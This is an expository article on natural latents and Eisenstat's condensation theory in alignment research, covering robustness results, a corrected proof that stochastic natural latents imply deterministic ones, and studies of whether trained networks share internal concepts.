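One of Wentworth and Lorell's readers described how people might use the theorem with an AI system. If a person cares about something redundant across certain future observations, and the system's internal variables mediate between those observations, the person could in principle read the answer from the system's model without making the observations. The reader added that people often care about things that the usual sensors don't come close to determining. In the Alignment Research Center's example of a diamond in a vault, the diamond's presence is one of these things if a thief can fool every sensor. The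 sensors would still agree, but someone could read from each only whether it indicated a diamond, not whether one was there.

### Noise and small disagreements

Exact natural latents are rare. If two sensors always report the same random bit, that bit is an exact natural latent, but it stops being one if the second sensor makes a mistake 1% of the time. All four combinations of reports are then possible, so only a constant can be read from both sensors without error. But a mediator has to contain about 0.99 bits to explain why the sensors agree so often.

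In the 1970s, information theorists introduced two measures of what observations share. Gács–Körner common information is the most that can be read exactly from each observation, and Wyner common information is the least that a mediator must contain. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, the two quantities differ for most distributions, including all Gaussian ones except degenerate cases. A follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution picked at random would almost never have one. In its example, two people watch one room through cameras in opposite corners. The room's contents are close to a natural latent, but not an exact one, because each camera misses something.

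In practice, agents have to rely on the approximate version of the theorem, which allows errors in mediation and redundancy but still requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the chosen observations. Wentworth and Lorell showed why this requirement matters in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their example, a channel receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is independent of it. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

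Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc also used. Seeing 50 output bits match the input would move Bob from near certainty to even odds. Yet the natural latent in Alice's model is the whole million-bit message, while the one in Bob's is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions almost perfectly.

An agent that adopts a new model because something surprised it therefore can't rely on the theorem, even if the surprise was small compared with everything it observes. The agent is safer if it adopts a model that makes the same predictions as the old one, for instance because the new model is simpler.

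Some readers doubted that the 2024 result was a flaw. One noted that a single clever experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works and change how researchers divide it into parts. That reader also thought a realistic agent would build separate concepts for Alice's and Bob's hypotheses and weigh them, as people do with incompatible theories. An agent that keeps both the feeding and reversed models of the sealed room does this. The same reader suggested measuring the distance between models by how differently they would lead agents to act, which would require comparing the models' predictions about interventions.

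Wentworth and Lorell found that a different natural latent works better in the channel example. The two agents still disagree about how likely each value of the variable is, but they roughly agree on what each value implies about the data. They extended this result to other cases, with a bound that gets worse as the number of observations grows. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, they acknowledged that the theorem is still not robust when agents only approximately agree on predictions, but said that a version based on Solomonoff induction partly avoids this problem.

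### A failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell also studied a looser kind of variable, the stochastic natural latent. One of their readers gave the example of a room where the mirror fogs up and people get goose pimples at about the same temperatures. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the mirror from a person's skin, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin. But the mirror doesn't show the exact temperature, so the temperature is not redundant in the strict sense that guarantees a translation.

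They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors of comparable size. Each observation nearly determines the value of a deterministic latent. In the example, this latent would be whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror. If an agent cared about the exact temperature, the translation would be guaranteed to preserve only this cruder fact.

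They offered a prize for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own proof that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) report finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. One step could increase the errors without limit. Harwood and Gillen's computer searches still supported the conjecture. For every distribution they searched, the best deterministic variable they found had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

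Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a proof of the conjecture in August 2026 after about a month of work with language models, and the proof-checking language Lean verified it. The proof shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others, also using AI, have since reduced the factor to 96, shown that it cannot be lower than 1.948, and proved a version for any number of observations.

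The size of the factor affects how useful the result is. If a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, then with a factor of 1,771 the deterministic one could have an error of almost 1.8 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no variable can hold. With a factor of 96, the error would be less than 0.1 bits.

The language model Claude Opus 5 disproved a stronger claim, that there is always a deterministic variable that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one with only a limited increase in redundancy error. It found a family of counterexamples in which the redundancy error grows by an arbitrarily large factor. This does not affect the 2025 theorem on translation, which already assumes a deterministic natural latent.

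### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that has to explain everything its observations share, but most things share some features with one group of things and other features with another. In a 2025 paper, Sam Eisenstat developed condensation, a theory for this more general case. *Elementary condensation* sums up the theory's claim as roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on them.

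Suppose two houses have two rooms each, and a log for each room records whether it is cold outside, whether the house's heating is on and whether the room's lamp is on. These facts are all independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The four logs have no natural latent. Only the weather can be read from every log, but it doesn't mediate between the logs, because two rooms in the same house also share their heating.

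Condensation allows a separate variable for each group of observations. Here, the weather affects all four logs, each house's heating affects two, and each lamp affects one, so there are seven 1-bit variables. The score for any set of logs is the total number of bits in the variables that affect them, and lower is better. One log depends on the weather, one heating system and one lamp, so its score is 3 bits, the lowest possible. An agent that put all 7 bits into one variable would make the same predictions but would need all 7 to describe a single room.

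Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduced the theory to a wider audience. His later essay, *Condensation and relevance*, contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation sorts information into pieces, so one can answer a typical question by looking up only a few. This would suit an agent whose utility function depends on a few features of the world, such as whether one house is warm.

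Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, explain Eisenstat's theorem about agreement. An arrangement is a perfect condensation if it has the lowest possible score on every set of observations. Among other things, each observation must be enough on its own to determine every shared variable that affects it. If two agents have perfect condensations, they agree on each variable taken together with the variables that cover larger groups of observations containing its group. Gillen and Chiang show that the corresponding result for natural latents is a special case, in which all the observations share one variable.

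The agents' models need not match variable by variable. Alice may have a variable for whether the heating is on, while Bob has one for whether the heating suits the weather, meaning on in cold weather and off in mild weather. Both models have perfect scores. If Alice values having the heating on, Bob needs both his variable and the weather to work out her utility, because no single variable in his model corresponds to "heating on".

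Scores are rarely perfect on real data, and when they aren't, information about one concept leaks into neighbouring ones. Gillen and Chiang describe a more general theorem by Eisenstat that covers this case. Under the theorem, a concept can be recovered from a somewhat larger set of the other agent's variables.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), by the theory's author, describes cases in which the current conditions are too strict. One is a picture of a tree, with one variable for the tree's position and overall shape and others for its branches. Agents can separate the two levels if the tree is much larger than any branch, because they can infer its overall shape without looking at any given branch. If the sizes are similar, the variables are harder to separate. Another case is a random walk, the path of something that steps left or right by chance. Two agents may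 divide the path at different points. Their variables then don't match one to one, but a few of one agent's variables nearly determine each of the other's.

In the sealed room, condensation doesn't guarantee a translation, and its best-scoring arrangement leaves out any variable for "fed". Such a variable would lengthen the description of the clicks by up to one bit and explain nothing about them. An agent that organised its concepts only by how well they condensed the clicks would therefore have no concept of the person inside.

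### Other ways to pin down hidden variables

Psychologists face the translation problem when they use hidden traits to explain test scores. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies factor analysis, the standard model for this, as a minimal case of a network that learns hidden variables. Even when researchers know the number of hidden variables and have fixed their rotation, the data do not fully determine each person's values on those variables.

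Suppose test scores predict half of the variation in a trait. Each person's trait is then the sum of a part that the scores predict and a remainder. Reversing the sign of everyone's remainder gives a second trait that fits the scores equally well. The correlation between the two traits is the predicted share minus the unpredicted share, which is zero here and would be 0.8 if the scores predicted 90% of the variation. Two agents who both wanted to help the people lowest in the trait could therefore choose quite different people, although they agreed about every test score. The theorem gives no guarantee here either, because the trait mediates between the scores but isn't redundant.

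Other researchers get a guarantee by comparing different kinds of data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that if classes of things differ enough from one another, a learner can identify the hidden concepts behind them without assuming the type of concept or the formula connecting the concepts to the data. When only some classes differ enough, local comparisons can still identify some of the concepts. Comparing data can't help in the sealed room, because the clicks have the same probabilities in every condition the agent could compare.

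### Do trained networks share an internal model?

The theorem describes what is possible for any two agents that make the same predictions. Trained networks might be more alike than the theorem requires, because people train them in similar ways on similar data. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that there could in principle be no faithful mapping between a network's concepts and a person's, but that this is probably not the usual case. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents where they exist, since these are the smallest variables that explain how observations are related.

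As evidence that networks converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that engineers have successfully merged separately adjusted networks. They also cite a 2024 study in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that performed well on many tasks represented images in similar ways. Huh and colleagues also found that better language models were more similar to vision models. They measured how much two networks overlap in which items they represent as close neighbours, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The best match between a language model and a vision model scored only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

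In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported evidence against convergence. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets very accurately, using 10 million simulated solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. The formula they found looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The network had learned to predict orbits without relying on anything that worked like a general law of gravity.

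This experiment tests which concepts a network readily applies to a new task. The network might still contain information about the forces in a form that the extra training failed to bring out, just as Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's that is hard to calculate. But an agent that valued something about those forces would need to find the function that recovers this information before it could use the network as its new model.

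Also in 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of networks that produce the same picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other, which had the same design, to reproduce the picture using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. The outputs were nearly identical, but the internal structures were very different. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one connection opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes distort the skull in ways that don't correspond to its parts.

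The two skull networks produce identical pictures, but changing a connection has different effects in each. An agent that wanted the mouth open could set one number in the Picbreeder network. In the other network, it would have to coordinate changes to many connections, and knowing that both networks draw the same skull would not help it find those changes.
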